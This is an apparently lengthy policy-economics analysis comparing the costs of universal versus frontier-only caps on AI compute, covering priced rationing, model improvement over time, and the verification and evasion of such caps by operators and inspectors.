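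*The Value of Scarce Water* (Olmstead and Mansur, 2011) uses household records from 11 North American cities to estimate the gain from replacing rationing with a price high enough to balance supply and demand. The gain would be worth more than 29 percent of what the households spend on water each year. Resources' *use prices to conserve water when supplies are scarce* puts the average gain at $96 per household per summer, compared with a rule that allows watering two days a week. The gain ranges from about $2 in Cambridge, Ontario, to $408 in one Californian water district.

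Restrictions on watering gardens target the right kind of use, since households would rather give up watering the garden than showering. They are still wasteful, because some households would pay a lot to save a lawn that others would happily let die. A government that told AI companies to stop bulk work first would make the same mistake. Suppose 2 of the 20 bulk units are worth 8 each to their users, the other 18 are worth 1 each, and ordinary units are worth 4 each. A ban on bulk work loses 34 in value. A price that cut the same number of units would stop the 18 low-value bulk units and 2 ordinary ones, and lose 26.

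Prices and equal shares can also give the same result. Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin (2025), in *The Economics of Large Language Models*, model a user who divides tokens among many tasks. The first few tokens on any task are extremely valuable, and each additional token improves the answer by less. They don't consider caps, but in their formula for the best division, each task gets a fixed share of the tokens, whatever the total. The best response to a 20 percent cut is therefore to use 20 percent fewer tokens on every task.

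In that model nobody drops a task, but every answer gets a little worse. With the figures from Bergemann and colleagues' example, the value of the output varies with the square root of the tokens used, so a 20 percent cut in tokens loses 11 percent of the value and a 50 percent cut loses 29 percent. Applied to the 640 in the invented market, those losses are about 68 and 187, and both fall between the priced and proportional results.

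Real AI work probably includes both kinds of task. An AI model can often answer a question with less reasoning and lose only some quality, but a half-finished software repair may be worth nothing. Another assumption in the economic model is that extra tokens help every task to the same degree. If translation stops improving after a few hundred tokens but research keeps improving, equal cuts become wasteful again.

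It is doubtful that developers of closed models would respond to a real cut in capacity by raising prices. Demirer and colleagues found that most closed models kept their launch price for as long as they were on OpenRouter. Weighted by use, closed models' prices changed in 0.9 percent of weekly observations, compared with 10.5 percent for open models. Subscribers pay a flat fee, so one more request costs them nothing until they reach a limit. A developer that lost a fifth of its capacity might keep its prices the same and lower everyone's limits, which is close to a proportional cut. But developers can change their list prices when they want to, as OpenAI did in July 2026.

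Tradable permits solve only part of this problem. A company whose customers have little use for compute can sell permits to one whose customers need more, but the buyer may still set the same usage limit for all its own customers.

Bidding is also flawed, because people can bid only what they can pay. Free users of a chatbot bid nothing, however much they value it, and the company serving them will bid only what it expects to earn from adverts or later subscriptions. Cutting use by price could therefore remove some very valuable free use along with the bulk work. Resources notes a similar trade-off for water. When water is priced, people willing to pay a lot use more than they would under rationing, and others use less. Some towns may prefer rationing, which leaves everybody with a brown lawn.

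### Chips for the people who switch

A frontier ban frees the chips that ran frontier models, and the example assumes that displaced users can use those chips. If the government removed them too, only 50 units would remain for everyone, and the loss would depend on how much compute the permitted models need.

Suppose a smaller model needs a fifth of the compute for the same task. That figure is invented too, although an open-weight token has often cost about a sixth as much as a closed one. The 50 displaced tasks then need 10 units, ordinary work keeps its 30, and bulk work gets the remaining 10, half of what it used before. This raises the loss from 200 to 210. If the permitted models needed as much compute as the frontier ones, the displaced users would outbid everybody else for all 50 units, since their work would still be worth 6 per unit. Ordinary and bulk work would stop, and the loss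 would be 340. Spare compute therefore matters much more when the permitted models need more compute.

Smaller models also help users under a universal cap. A frontier user who loses 20 percent of their compute can keep 75 percent of their tasks on the frontier model and move the rest to a small one. Each moved task uses 80 percent less compute, so moving 25 percent of the tasks saves the required 20 percent. If moved tasks retain 60 percent of their value, this user loses 10 percent of the total value instead of 20 percent.

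In the next table, only frontier users can switch to a smaller model, because many users in the other two groups already use small ones. If those groups could also switch, the universal cuts would cost even less.

| Policy | No switching under the universal cap | Switching, 60% retained | Switching, 90% retained | Frontier ban is cheaper if retained value exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal cut of 20%, priced | 20 | 20 | 20 | Never cheaper |
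| Universal cut of 20%, proportional | 128 | 78 | 41 | 93% |
| Universal cut of 50%, priced | 140 | 140 | 58 | 84% |
| Universal cut of 50%, proportional | 320 | 195 | 101 | 63% |
| Frontier ban | – | 200 | 50 | – |

The thresholds in the last column, which allow switching under both caps, are all higher than before. At 60 percent retained value, the frontier ban now costs more than every universal cut in the table, including the proportional halving. At 90 percent, it costs less than both halvings but still more than both 20 percent cuts.

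Under the priced halving, users give up the work that loses the least value per unit freed. If a frontier task keeps 60 percent of its value on a small model, moving it loses 4 and frees four fifths of a unit, a loss of 5 per unit freed. Stopping ordinary work loses only 4 per unit, so users stop ordinary work instead, and the total loss stays at 140. If the task keeps 90 percent of its value, moving it loses only 1.25 per unit freed, so users drop the bulk work, move 37.5 frontier tasks to small models and keep all their ordinary work.

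The frontier ban never beats the priced 20 percent cut because it forces users to move all 50 frontier tasks to small models, whether or not anyone needs the 40 units of compute this frees. Users could meet any universal cut of up to 40 percent by making some or all of the same moves, and a price lets them look for cheaper options. A priced cut of that size therefore can't cost more than the frontier ban, however good the permitted models are. This result depends on the price reaching users and on their bids reflecting what the work is worth.

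### Who collects the scarcity premium

Users lose far more from a priced cut than society does, because those who keep their compute pay more for it. Suppose the price before the cap just covered the cost of serving, so users received the whole 640. After a 20 percent cut, the price must rise by at least 1 per unit to make the bulk users leave, but by no more than 4, or ordinary users would leave too.

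| Priced universal cut | Loss to society | Extra price per unit | Extra paid by remaining users | Total loss to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 1 to 4 | 80 to 320 | 100 to 340 |
| 50% | 140 | 4 to 10 | 200 to 500 | 340 to 640 |

The extra payments are a transfer, not a social cost, but they may determine who supports the policy. At the top of the range for a 50 percent cut, frontier users keep all their compute but gain nothing from it, because the price rises to the full value of their work.

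Who collects the scarcity premium depends on what the law limits. If it limits the number of chips, chip owners collect the premium. If it limits use through permits, some chips stand idle, chip rents fall, and permit holders collect the premium. A government that auctioned the permits would collect it instead and could return it to users.

*AI Cap-and-Trade* would give permits away, for fear that companies would otherwise move abroad. Each company's allocation depends on how much computing it already does, multiplied by an efficiency benchmark and an adjustment factor. The largest companies would receive the most, and efficient small ones could sell what they didn't need. In the paper's model, a company weighs its models' errors, which shrink as it uses more computing, against the cost. Its chosen amount of computing is

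x = (k ÷ (a + b))^(1 ÷ (k + 1))

where a is the cost of each operation, b the price of a permit for it, and k describes how quickly errors shrink. Without permits, b is zero. If k is 1 and a permit costs as much as the operation itself, the company uses 29 percent less.

*AI Cap-and-Trade* emphasises that a company with enough permits can be better off than before. With the same values for k and b, a company gains when its free permits cover more than 83 percent of its former use. But if every company in the model faces the same costs and there are just enough permits for the new total, the average company receives permits for only 71 percent of its former use. Some companies can still gain, but only by selling permits to others. The model doesn't include customers, so it can't be used to estimate how much of the permit price they would pay.

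AI companies faced some scarcity of computing in 2026 even without a cap. Nebius, which rents out AI chips, raised its hourly price for an H100 from $3.85 to $4.50, effective October 1, according to Zhao's article *GPU云服务掀涨价潮* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. A customer renting 1,000 of these chips all year would pay $5.7 million more for the same computing. Zhao adds that the price of the newer B300 had risen about 56 percent since before May.

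Customers who needed chips immediately paid the most. Long's *“AI云两强”CoreWeave和Nebius业绩强劲* cites Morgan Stanley figures showing that Nebius's three-to-six-month contracts were bringing in over $40 million a year per megawatt of capacity, more than three times the 2026 baseline of about $12 million. Rents for older chips had risen by over 30 percent since the first quarter. Those chips were no better than before, so most of the increase was a transfer from customers to owners.

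The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply by late November. High rents had given companies a reason to install more chips, which eventually brings rents down. A binding universal cap would block that correction, so the premium could last as long as demand stayed above the limit. The oversupply also makes the spare-compute assumption more believable, at least for a frontier ban that began now.

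A frontier ban would instead push the price of compute down. In the example, displaced users need 10 units rather than 50, so total demand falls from 100 to 60 and chip owners have to cut their rents or find new customers. Frontier developers lose their profits. Exempt developers and hosts gain customers, but they probably won't earn large margins if the best exempt models are open-weight, because anybody with chips can host those models. Demirer and colleagues counted more than 20 hosts for some open models, and found 90 companies offering inference on OpenRouter in December 2025, up from 27 about a year earlier.

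### The comparison with market figures

The same calculation is possible with rough figures for the real market. It treats each dollar spent on language models as a dollar of value. This is surely wrong, but it matters less than it seems because a common multiplier raises the cost of both caps by the same proportion. Spending on language models is about $110 billion a year, counting Anthropic, OpenAI and the two large open-weight hosts but not Google. Flagship models account for about $17 billion of that in the low estimate, $60 billion in the middle estimate and $87 billion in the high estimate.

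How much value users would keep depends on the mix of work. Programming made up nearly half of the tokens on OpenRouter in late 2025, according to Demirer and colleagues, though MIT Sloan puts OpenRouter at only about 1 percent of world spending on inference. If half of flagship spending goes to long coding tasks, a quarter to research and similar work, and a quarter to drafting and general questions, users would keep between 55 and 89 percent of the value with models six months behind the frontier. A flagship ban would then cost $2 billion to $8 billion a year in the low case, $7 billion to $27 billion in the middle case and $10 billion to $39 billion in the high case.

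A universal cut of 20 percent removes 20 percent of the $110 billion under a proportional rule, and a 50 percent cut removes half. Under a priced rule, the same cuts remove 4 and 25 percent, on the earlier assumption of straight-line demand. Advertising adds little to these losses. If a tenfold change in compute moves advertising revenue by 3 percent, a 20 percent cut costs Meta and Google about $1.5 billion of their $506 billion, and a 50 percent cut about $4.6 billion. Under a ban, the same businesses could lose from $20 billion to $500 billion. AI other than language models therefore determines how costly a universal ban would be, but hardly affects the cost of a moderate cut.

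The last three columns show the retained value above which a flagship ban costs less than the universal cap.

| Universal cap | Yearly loss | Flagships earn $17 billion | $60 billion | $87 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% cut, priced | $6 billion | 65% | 90% | 93% |
| 20% cut, proportional | $23 billion | Any | 61% | 73% |
| 50% cut, priced | $32 billion | Any | 47% | 63% |
| 50% cut, proportional | $60 billion | Any | 1% | 32% |
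| Ban | $130–610 billion | Any | Any | Any |

In the middle case, the priced 20 percent cut is cheaper than a flagship ban across the whole range of 55 to 89 percent, though only barely at the top. The flagship ban is cheaper than either 50 percent cut across the same range. The proportional 20 percent cut is cheaper than the ban below 61 percent and more expensive above it. That threshold rises to 74 percent if flagship users under the universal cap can move some of their work to models that need a fifth of the compute.

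Valuing language-model use at a multiple of its price hardly changes these thresholds. If every dollar of spending brought five dollars of value, the 61 percent would become 63 percent. Free use could change them much more, because the spending figures exclude it. American consumers get about $183 billion a year of benefit from chatbots beyond what they pay, and most of them don't use flagships. If all of that benefit came from models below the line, and paid use were worth 2.5 times its price, a proportional 20 percent cut would cost about $93 billion, and the flagship ban would be cheaper at any retained value above 38 percent. The first assumption is probably too strong, since some of the $183 billion belongs to people who pay for the best models, but counting free use still favours the narrow cap. Counting self-driving taxis, fraud checks and the other specialised systems missing from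 the table would favour it too. A proportional cut would hit all of them, while under a priced cut most of their operators could probably outbid other users.

If the line is drawn lower, the universal cap is more likely to be the cheaper one. Suppose a frontier ban catches nearly all closed models, which bring in about $105 billion, and leaves users with models 15 months behind. Applying the lower retained values to the same mix of flagship work, flagship users would keep 28 to 74 percent of the value. Users of the cheaper closed models might keep 65 to 100 percent. Overall, users would keep 44 to 85 percent, so the ban would cost $16 billion to $59 billion. It would cost less than a priced halving of all AI use only if users kept more than 69 percent overall, and less than a proportional 20 percent cut only if they kept more than 78 percent.

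## How does the comparison change as models improve?

The cost estimates so far are for a cap that starts today. The cost of a cap that lasts for years also depends on how its effects change over time. Under a fixed training-compute line, exempt models keep improving but fall further behind the models that companies could otherwise sell. A line that moves with the frontier keeps users a steady number of months behind it. A freeze on all serving becomes more restrictive quickly because demand for tokens has been growing about tenfold a year. On recent trends, the freeze would cost more than either frontier-only cap within two years.

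### A fixed line at 10^26 FLOP

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the compute needed falls about threefold a year. A training run that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would then have needed only about 1,000 two years later. At that rate, a tenfold fall takes

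log 10 ÷ log 3 = 2.1 years

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a newer and much faster estimate, a median fall of about tenfold a year. The estimate comes from very few models, and individual results range from twofold to 400-fold, so the paper calls the method quite unreliable. The table shows what three of these rates would mean for a line at 10^26.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until a model at the line matches one that takes 10^27 FLOP today | Size of today's training run that a model at the line matches in three years |
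|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 3.3 years | 8 × 10^26 |
| Threefold | 2.1 years | 2.7 × 10^27 |
| Tenfold | 1 year | 10^29 |

Compared with today's frontier, the cap would soon cost and restrain very little, because users of exempt models would have the capabilities that today's frontier models offer. Scher and colleagues accept that their own 10^24 limit on training would also restrain less over time. They expect models trained at the limit to be more capable, perhaps much more, by the time an agreement takes effect. Their plan therefore restricts research on better algorithms and lets member countries change the threshold.

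A government could keep the restraint constant by cutting the threshold to a third of its level each year, from 10^26 to 10^25 after 2.1 years and 10^24 after 4.2 years. Exempt models might still get cheaper to run, but users would no longer get better ones.

Today's frontier is the wrong baseline for costs, however, because without a cap the frontier would have kept moving. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts growth in the training compute of frontier language models at fivefold a year since 2020. If compute needs also fall threefold a year, the frontier advances as though its compute had grown 15-fold. Models held at a fixed line get only the threefold part. If capability rises with the logarithm of this combined figure, their share of the progress is

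log 3 ÷ log 15 = 41 percent

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has been rising by 14 points a year, so models at the line would gain 5.7 points a year. If compute needs fall tenfold a year instead, those models would gain 59 percent of that increase, or 8.2 points. Recent open-weight models have improved at a similar rate. Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scored six points higher than the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, with 45 percent more training compute. After subtracting one or two points for the extra compute, the gain over those eight months works out to six or seven points a year.

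Exempt models would therefore fall another five to seven months behind for each year the cap lasted. If they started level with the frontier, they would be six months behind after 10 to 15 months.

Exempt models could fall behind the frontier faster. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes, the switch to the transformer (the network design behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and training data. Both save more compute in large training runs than in small ones. Part of the apparently steady progress may therefore come from the growth of training runs, and a fixed training-compute threshold would stop that growth for exempt models.

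Using more inference can make up some of the difference. In research that Ord cites, using ten times as much inference on a task improved performance as much as using 3 to 10 times as much pre-training, which is equivalent to one to two years of progress at the threefold annual rate.

### A moving line as a delay

One of the relative lines described earlier covers any model that scores higher than the best one on sale six months before. If a government banned models above this line, the line would never move, because no better model could go on sale and raise it. For the line to move, the law would have to count models that companies have built but can't sell, or go by the date when a model finished training, as the AI Futures Project does in its nine-month rule for models used in AI research.

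A line that does move works as a delay. If better models multiply the value of some kind of work by g each year, a delay of d years costs this fraction of the value:

1 − g^(−d)

The table applies this to the middle estimate of flagship-model revenue, $60 billion a year, again counting each dollar of spending as a dollar of value.

| Yearly gain in value from better models | Loss from a 6-month delay | Loss from a 12-month delay |
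|---|---|---|
| 12% | 5% ($3 billion) | 11% ($6 billion) |
| 26% | 11% ($7 billion) | 21% ($12 billion) |
| 100% | 29% ($18 billion) | 50% ($30 billion) |
| 230% | 45% ($27 billion) | 70% ($42 billion) |

The 12 percent row roughly matches the trials on ordinary work, in which models a year older kept up to 89 percent of the benefit. The 26 and 230 percent rows match the upper and lower ends of the earlier estimate that flagship users would keep between 55 and 89 percent of their value with models six months behind. That range is wide because better models caused only part of the recent growth in AI's value, and the size of that part is unknown.

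A delay of fixed length sets users back further when models improve faster. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two before. A six-month delay used to put users about four points behind the best model and now puts them about seven behind. If progress doubled in speed again, the same delay would put them 14 points behind, as much as a year's delay does today. A line set seven points below the best model would keep the gap constant, and the delay would shrink to three months. Users would lose less, but a government would have less time to respond just when models were changing fastest.

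Falling prices reduce the cost of waiting, because a new capability is most expensive when it first appears. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching given scores on five benchmarks. That price fell 13-fold a year on average. It fell 66 percent a quarter at first and 32 percent a quarter two years later. At the initial rate, the price after two quarters is 12 percent of what it was at launch.

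A customer who had to wait six months might therefore pay about a ninth of the launch price, and many customers wouldn't have bought at launch anyway. But Roodman and Bye suggest that part of the early fall in price happens because competition removes the first seller's premium, and this competition can't start while nobody is allowed to sell. The customers who spend most also buy early, since models no more than six months old bring in over 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue.

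### How soon a freeze would bind

A freeze on the compute now used for serving would bind on the first day, while a freeze on the number of installed chips would leave some slack at first. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) makes it possible to estimate that slack.

Epoch AI calculates how many tokens the world's newest Nvidia chips could produce if they all ran the open-weight model Kimi K2.6. These chips made up roughly 40 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. To answer a request, the chips first process the whole input in parallel, and the amount of arithmetic this takes limits their speed. They then write the answer one token at a time. For each token they have to read the model's parameters and their stored notes on the input from memory, which limits the speed of this second stage. Epoch AI adjusted the calculation to fit 111 real test runs.

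Long inputs slow both stages. For requests with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, the chips could produce 20 billion output tokens a second. With 128,000 input tokens, which is common in long coding sessions, they could produce only 500 million.

Demand is harder to estimate. Epoch AI starts from the heaviest users, including some Apple engineers who may spend up to $300 a day on tokens, and Meta, whose 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month. If every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as these users, together they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. Token counts for Google, and for all providers together, have grown about tenfold a year.

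Dividing capacity by demand gives the slack, and assuming tenfold yearly growth gives the time until the slack runs out. Capacity and demand have probably each grown about 3.4-fold since Epoch AI made its estimates, so the ratios should still be roughly right.

| Typical request | Output tokens a second the chips could produce | Freeze binds after, low demand | Freeze binds after, high demand |
|---|---|---|---|
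| 8,000 input tokens | 20 billion | 2 years | 8 months |
| 25,000 input tokens | 6 billion | 18 months | 2 months |
| 128,000 input tokens | 500 million | 5 months | At once |

The calculation leaves out the other 60 percent of computing power, which would add spare capacity, and the chips that companies need for training and other AI, which would remove it. Long coding sessions are probably the best guide to when a freeze would start to hurt, because agents account for much of the growth. In the spring, Anthropic was already reducing customers' allowances at busy hours.

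Without a freeze, inference capacity for a model of fixed size would grow by a factor of 3.4 a year, well short of tenfold. Epoch AI expects a shortage in which everyday users move to smaller models and the largest models are used mainly for the most productive work, such as coding. A universal cut allocated by price would have the same effect. A freeze would bring the shortage on sooner and prevent companies from ending it by building more capacity.

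### More work from the same compute

A freeze fixes the amount of compute, but the amount of work done with that compute can still grow. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) finds that the price of a given benchmark score has fallen 5- to 10-fold a year. Better chips, better algorithms and market forces all contributed, so the compute needed for each task must have fallen more slowly than the price.

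Customers may not use these savings to do more of the same work. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a price index from about 21,000 posted prices, adjusted for model quality. The index roughly halved each year, a much slower fall than the other estimates. But the price of a completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models increased token use faster than token prices fell. If customers under a freeze kept choosing models that think for longer, the efficiency gains would go into better answers and leave little room for new tasks.

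All these measures depend on benchmarks. When Zhu dropped the benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data, the ranking of models hardly changed, but the yearly price trend moved by 0.49 log points, about two thirds the size of the main result.

The effect of a freeze also depends on whether it limits total FLOP/s or installed chips. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, compares 4.6-fold growth in capacity for agents with 2.6-fold growth in raw computing power. Newer chips have faster memory and other improvements that FLOP/s does not measure, so each unit of FLOP/s could do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. A freeze on FLOP/s would let companies keep this gain by replacing old chips, but a freeze on installed chips would not.

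If demand grows tenfold and permitted work grows by a factor of 1.8, the freeze blocks 82 percent of demand after one year. If the compute needed per task also falls to a third, permitted work grows by a factor of 5.3 and the freeze blocks 47 percent. If compute goes to the highest bidders, the share of value lost is the square of the share blocked, as in the earlier textbook market.

The table compares this freeze with the two frontier-only bans. The assumptions are that frontier work makes up 55 percent of all value, the same as its share of spending in the middle estimate, and that better models raise the value of that work by 26 to 230 percent a year.

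| Limit | Share of language-model value lost after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier ban with a six-month delay | 6–25% | 6–25% |
| Frontier ban with a fixed line, exempt models level with the frontier at the start | 5–28% | 9–41% |
| Freeze on all serving, in FLOP/s | 22–68% | 52–94% |

The freeze is probably the most expensive of the three after one year, and clearly so after two. Its estimated costs may be too high because they assume that new tokens are worth as much as existing ones. Much of the recent growth came from cheap tokens, such as those in search summaries, and some of it happened only because prices fell. A government could avoid most of the cost by letting the limit rise each year, though the limit would have no effect if it rose as fast as demand.

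### Spending plans and revenue

The same percentages will mean larger sums if the market keeps growing. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the start of 2026 to $30 billion at the end of March and reportedly about $45 billion by May. Tripling every quarter would multiply revenue about 80-fold in a year, which Epoch AI considered almost certainly unsustainable. Growth did slow, and third-quarter revenue was about $68 billion at an annual rate.

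The companies' spending plans indirectly indicate how much they expect to earn, since the companies will eventually have to pay for their compute. OpenAI's president testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Its annualised revenue in July was about $40 billion. OpenAI forecast internally that its data centres would have more than 10 gigawatts of capacity in 2027, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

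These company-wide figures don't separate flagship models from cheaper ones, so a projection of exposed revenue has to assume a split. This one assumes that flagships keep their 57 percent share of the two companies' revenue. Flagships would then earn about $93 billion in mid-2028 if the $105 billion total from mid-2026 grew by a quarter each year, or about $240 billion if it doubled each year. A six-month delay that eliminated 11 percent of that revenue would cost $10 billion in the first case and $26 billion in the second.

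The frontier companies' share of all AI compute may grow too. In May, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute. In its illustration, the two companies start at 20 percent and quadruple their compute each year while the world's supply triples, so their share reaches about 80 percent within five years. A frontier-only cap would then cover most of the industry, and its cost would be closer to that of a universal cap. But spending on AI chips and data centres was already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI doubts it can keep growing so fast unless AI starts speeding up the whole economy.

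### What exempt models learn from frontier ones

The case for a frontier-only cap relies on exempt models being good and getting better. Some of their progress comes from the models the cap would remove. Developers train smaller models on the outputs of stronger ones, copy methods that worked at the frontier, and use the best available models to write their code. A cap could therefore slow the progress of exempt models and hurt people who have never used a frontier model.

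The AI Futures Project's estimates for China indicate how large this effect might be. It thinks Chinese developers are about 4 to 8 months behind American ones but would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped, because much of their progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms. They would be making 4 to 8 months of progress in 12 months, which is a third to two thirds of the usual pace. If exempt models slowed this much, a model at the 10^26 line would need three to six years, instead of 2.1, to match one that takes 10^27 today.

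That is the group's judgement, not a measurement. Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company might catch up only around six months into an American pause, which is about the size of the lead and leaves little room for a slowdown. Epoch AI found that the gap between open-weight and closed models had widened only slightly between October 2025 and the following spring. Copying could explain why the gap stayed so steady, but so could independent research at a similar speed.

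The evidence suggests that exempt developers could make considerable algorithmic progress without frontier models. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pre-training improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute each took to develop. Researchers could have developed half of them with no more than eight H100s, or with no more total compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. Among improvements that took significant resources, the compute required has doubled every year. The catalogue doesn't cover distillation or the later training that produces reasoning models, where outputs from a stronger model may help most.

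A cap on serving would also leave frontier research legal. OpenAI could still train a flagship, keep it internal and use it to teach a small model that it could legally sell. An open-weight developer with no flagship could not buy the outputs of OpenAI's, so the cap would favour the largest closed companies over the independent developers whose models hold prices down. If the law counted the teacher's training compute towards the student's, as Aguirre's definition does, large companies would lose this route too. They would then have less reason to pay for frontier training, because they could sell neither the flagship nor the models it taught.

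As a rough calculation, suppose a frontier ban halves the pace at which exempt models improve, and better models add 12 percent a year to the value of ordinary work. After one year, exempt models are six months behind where they would have been, and their users lose about 5 percent of the value they would otherwise get. That is about $3 billion on the $50 billion of language-model spending that doesn't go to flagships, and $10 billion on the $183 billion of benefit to American consumers. After three years, even if the market hasn't grown, the combined loss is about $36 billion a year, more than the $7 billion to $27 billion estimated earlier for the direct loss of flagships. If exempt models don't slow down, this cost is zero.

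With a six-month delay, other developers could still learn from each frontier model once it went on sale, so exempt models would lag further behind but keep improving at the usual pace. A universal cut of 20 percent would leave every frontier model available to learn from. Counting this learning therefore makes a permanent frontier ban look worse relative to a moderate universal cut.

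## What do enforcement and evasion add to each cost?

Enforcing a frontier-only cap costs more than enforcing a universal one, because inspectors must know which model each chip is running as well as how much work it does. With well-configured software, the extra computing would probably cost less than $1 billion a year. Evasion makes either cap look cheaper, but only because the cap then restricts less.

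### What an inspector has to prove

A universal cap on AI chips requires counting the chips and the hours they run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests electricity meters on each server's power supply, with cameras and tamper-evident packaging to expose cheating. Cloud companies already record chip-hours, chip types and power draw for commercial reasons, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

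Inspectors can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation by power readings alone, so the simplest universal cap would limit every use of AI chips and restrict some scientists too. To enforce a limit in operations, inspectors must also assume how efficiently each operator uses its chips. If they assume 40 percent of full speed and a small host manages only 20 percent, they will count twice as many operations as it performed.

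For a frontier-only cap, inspectors also need proof of which model produced each answer. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) describes how this could work. The operator declares a digital fingerprint of the model and lists the chips that will run it. Its hardware then makes a cryptographic commitment to each request and answer, which is a short code that hides their contents and prevents the operator from changing the record later. Inspectors pick some requests at random, and a neutral data centre reruns them on the declared model.

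The sample can be small. If an operator secretly uses a banned model for one request in 1,000, checking 3,000 random requests gives a 95 percent chance of including at least one of those made to the banned model. Re-running 3,000 requests of 1,000 tokens each on a model with 100 billion parameters would take one H100 about ten minutes at full speed.

This only works if the operator recorded every request. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, proposes a way to detect unrecorded requests. Chips process requests in batches, and the batch size usually affects tiny rounding errors in the output. An inspector who knows the declared batch size and the exact software can reproduce those errors, so hidden requests would often cause a mismatch. Logging the batch size adds almost no overhead for the operator, whereas an earlier method that made outputs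 independent of batch size slowed serving by about 20 percent. *DiFR* (2025) also proposes checking samples after the fact, with no overhead for the provider.

The inspector needs a copy of the model to run these checks. It also needs a lot of chip memory, as *TensorCommitments* (2026) points out about a similar method. Anyone can download an open-weight model, but the owner of a closed model would have to trust the neutral data centre with a valuable secret, as would a firm that has adapted an open-weight model to its own data.

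Ansari rates the readiness of 20 ways to monitor, verify or control inference. Fifteen rely on technology that large providers already sell, including token metering. Secure hardware that proves which model ran is probably two to three years from general use, and mathematical proofs that could replace it are five to ten years away. These ratings assume a cooperative provider. Against a government that runs its own chips, Ansari finds 17 of the 20 inadequate and the other three partly effective.

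Harack and colleagues are more optimistic and think countries could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they built special equipment and inspected each other's sites. The two views are compatible because Ansari rates what companies sell now. But a government that adopted a frontier-only cap tomorrow could meter tokens much more reliably than it could identify models.

### Who pays for the checks

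The table assumes that both caps cover data centres but not phones or laptops.

| Who pays | Universal cap | Frontier-only cap |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | Metering | Metering, proof of the model, training records |
| Hosts of exempt models | Metering | The same proof, though their models are legal |
| Users | Little loss of privacy | Inspectors' systems may process their requests |
| Governments | Meters and site visits | Meters, site visits and a secure place to re-run requests |

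Exempt hosts have to prove which models they run because a banned model could otherwise pass as a legal one. Ansari compares checking individual requests to communications surveillance, and it is unclear whether existing privacy laws would allow such checks.

The best overhead figures are for "confidential computing", a chip mode that encrypts data in use and can support proof of which software is running. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) tested a machine with eight B200 chips with the mode on and off. The mode slowed serving by about 1 to 3 percent when they configured the software well, but by 30 to 40 percent with standard software. They work for Confidential.ai, which may have an interest in a low figure, but they say Nvidia found a similarly low overhead. They did not test whether the protection is secure or measure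 the overhead of producing the proof.

If half of the $50 billion spent each year on non-flagship models pays for computing, offsetting a 1 to 3 percent slowdown would cost $0.3 billion to $0.8 billion a year. Offsetting a 30 to 40 percent slowdown would take 43 to 67 percent more computing, or $11 billion to $17 billion a year. That is comparable to the direct loss from a flagship ban, estimated earlier at $7 billion to $27 billion, so providers would have a strong reason to fix their software.

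Small hosts may find this harder. Some keep many models and load each one when a customer asks for it. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) tested that pattern on an H100 and found that throughput was 45 to 70 percent higher with the confidential mode off, so a host that switched it on would lose 31 to 41 percent of its output. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, tasks with long inputs and short answers, such as extracting data from documents, also slowed down more than most. Much of that work runs on cheap models that a frontier-only cap would exempt.

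Older chips lack the confidential mode. Harack and colleagues think separate monitoring devices on the network might take only several months to develop, but they don't give a cost. Scher and colleagues' rule requires operators to switch off unverifiable hardware, so an exempt host with old chips could lose its whole business.

### Sites too small to find

Inspectors can only check sites they know about. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Investigators could probably trace many of these too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. Inspectors also need to know where the chips are, and Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers only 15 percent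 of them, though it was not meant to be complete.

Smaller sites are harder to find because they look like ordinary buildings. The last column uses 2023 estimates, which probably miss some sites.

| H100s on site | Visible from outside | Data centres at least this large |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Cooling towers or large chillers on a fairly small building | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
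| 100 | A shipping container with ordinary air conditioning | 10,000 to 30,000 |

In one test, a program that searches satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts, roughly the power use of 10,000 H100s, but missed all of the few smaller ones. Electricity records don't help much in finding the smallest sites, because millions of American businesses use as much power as 100 H100s. An owner who tries to hide a site, for example by generating its own electricity, might conceal even 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

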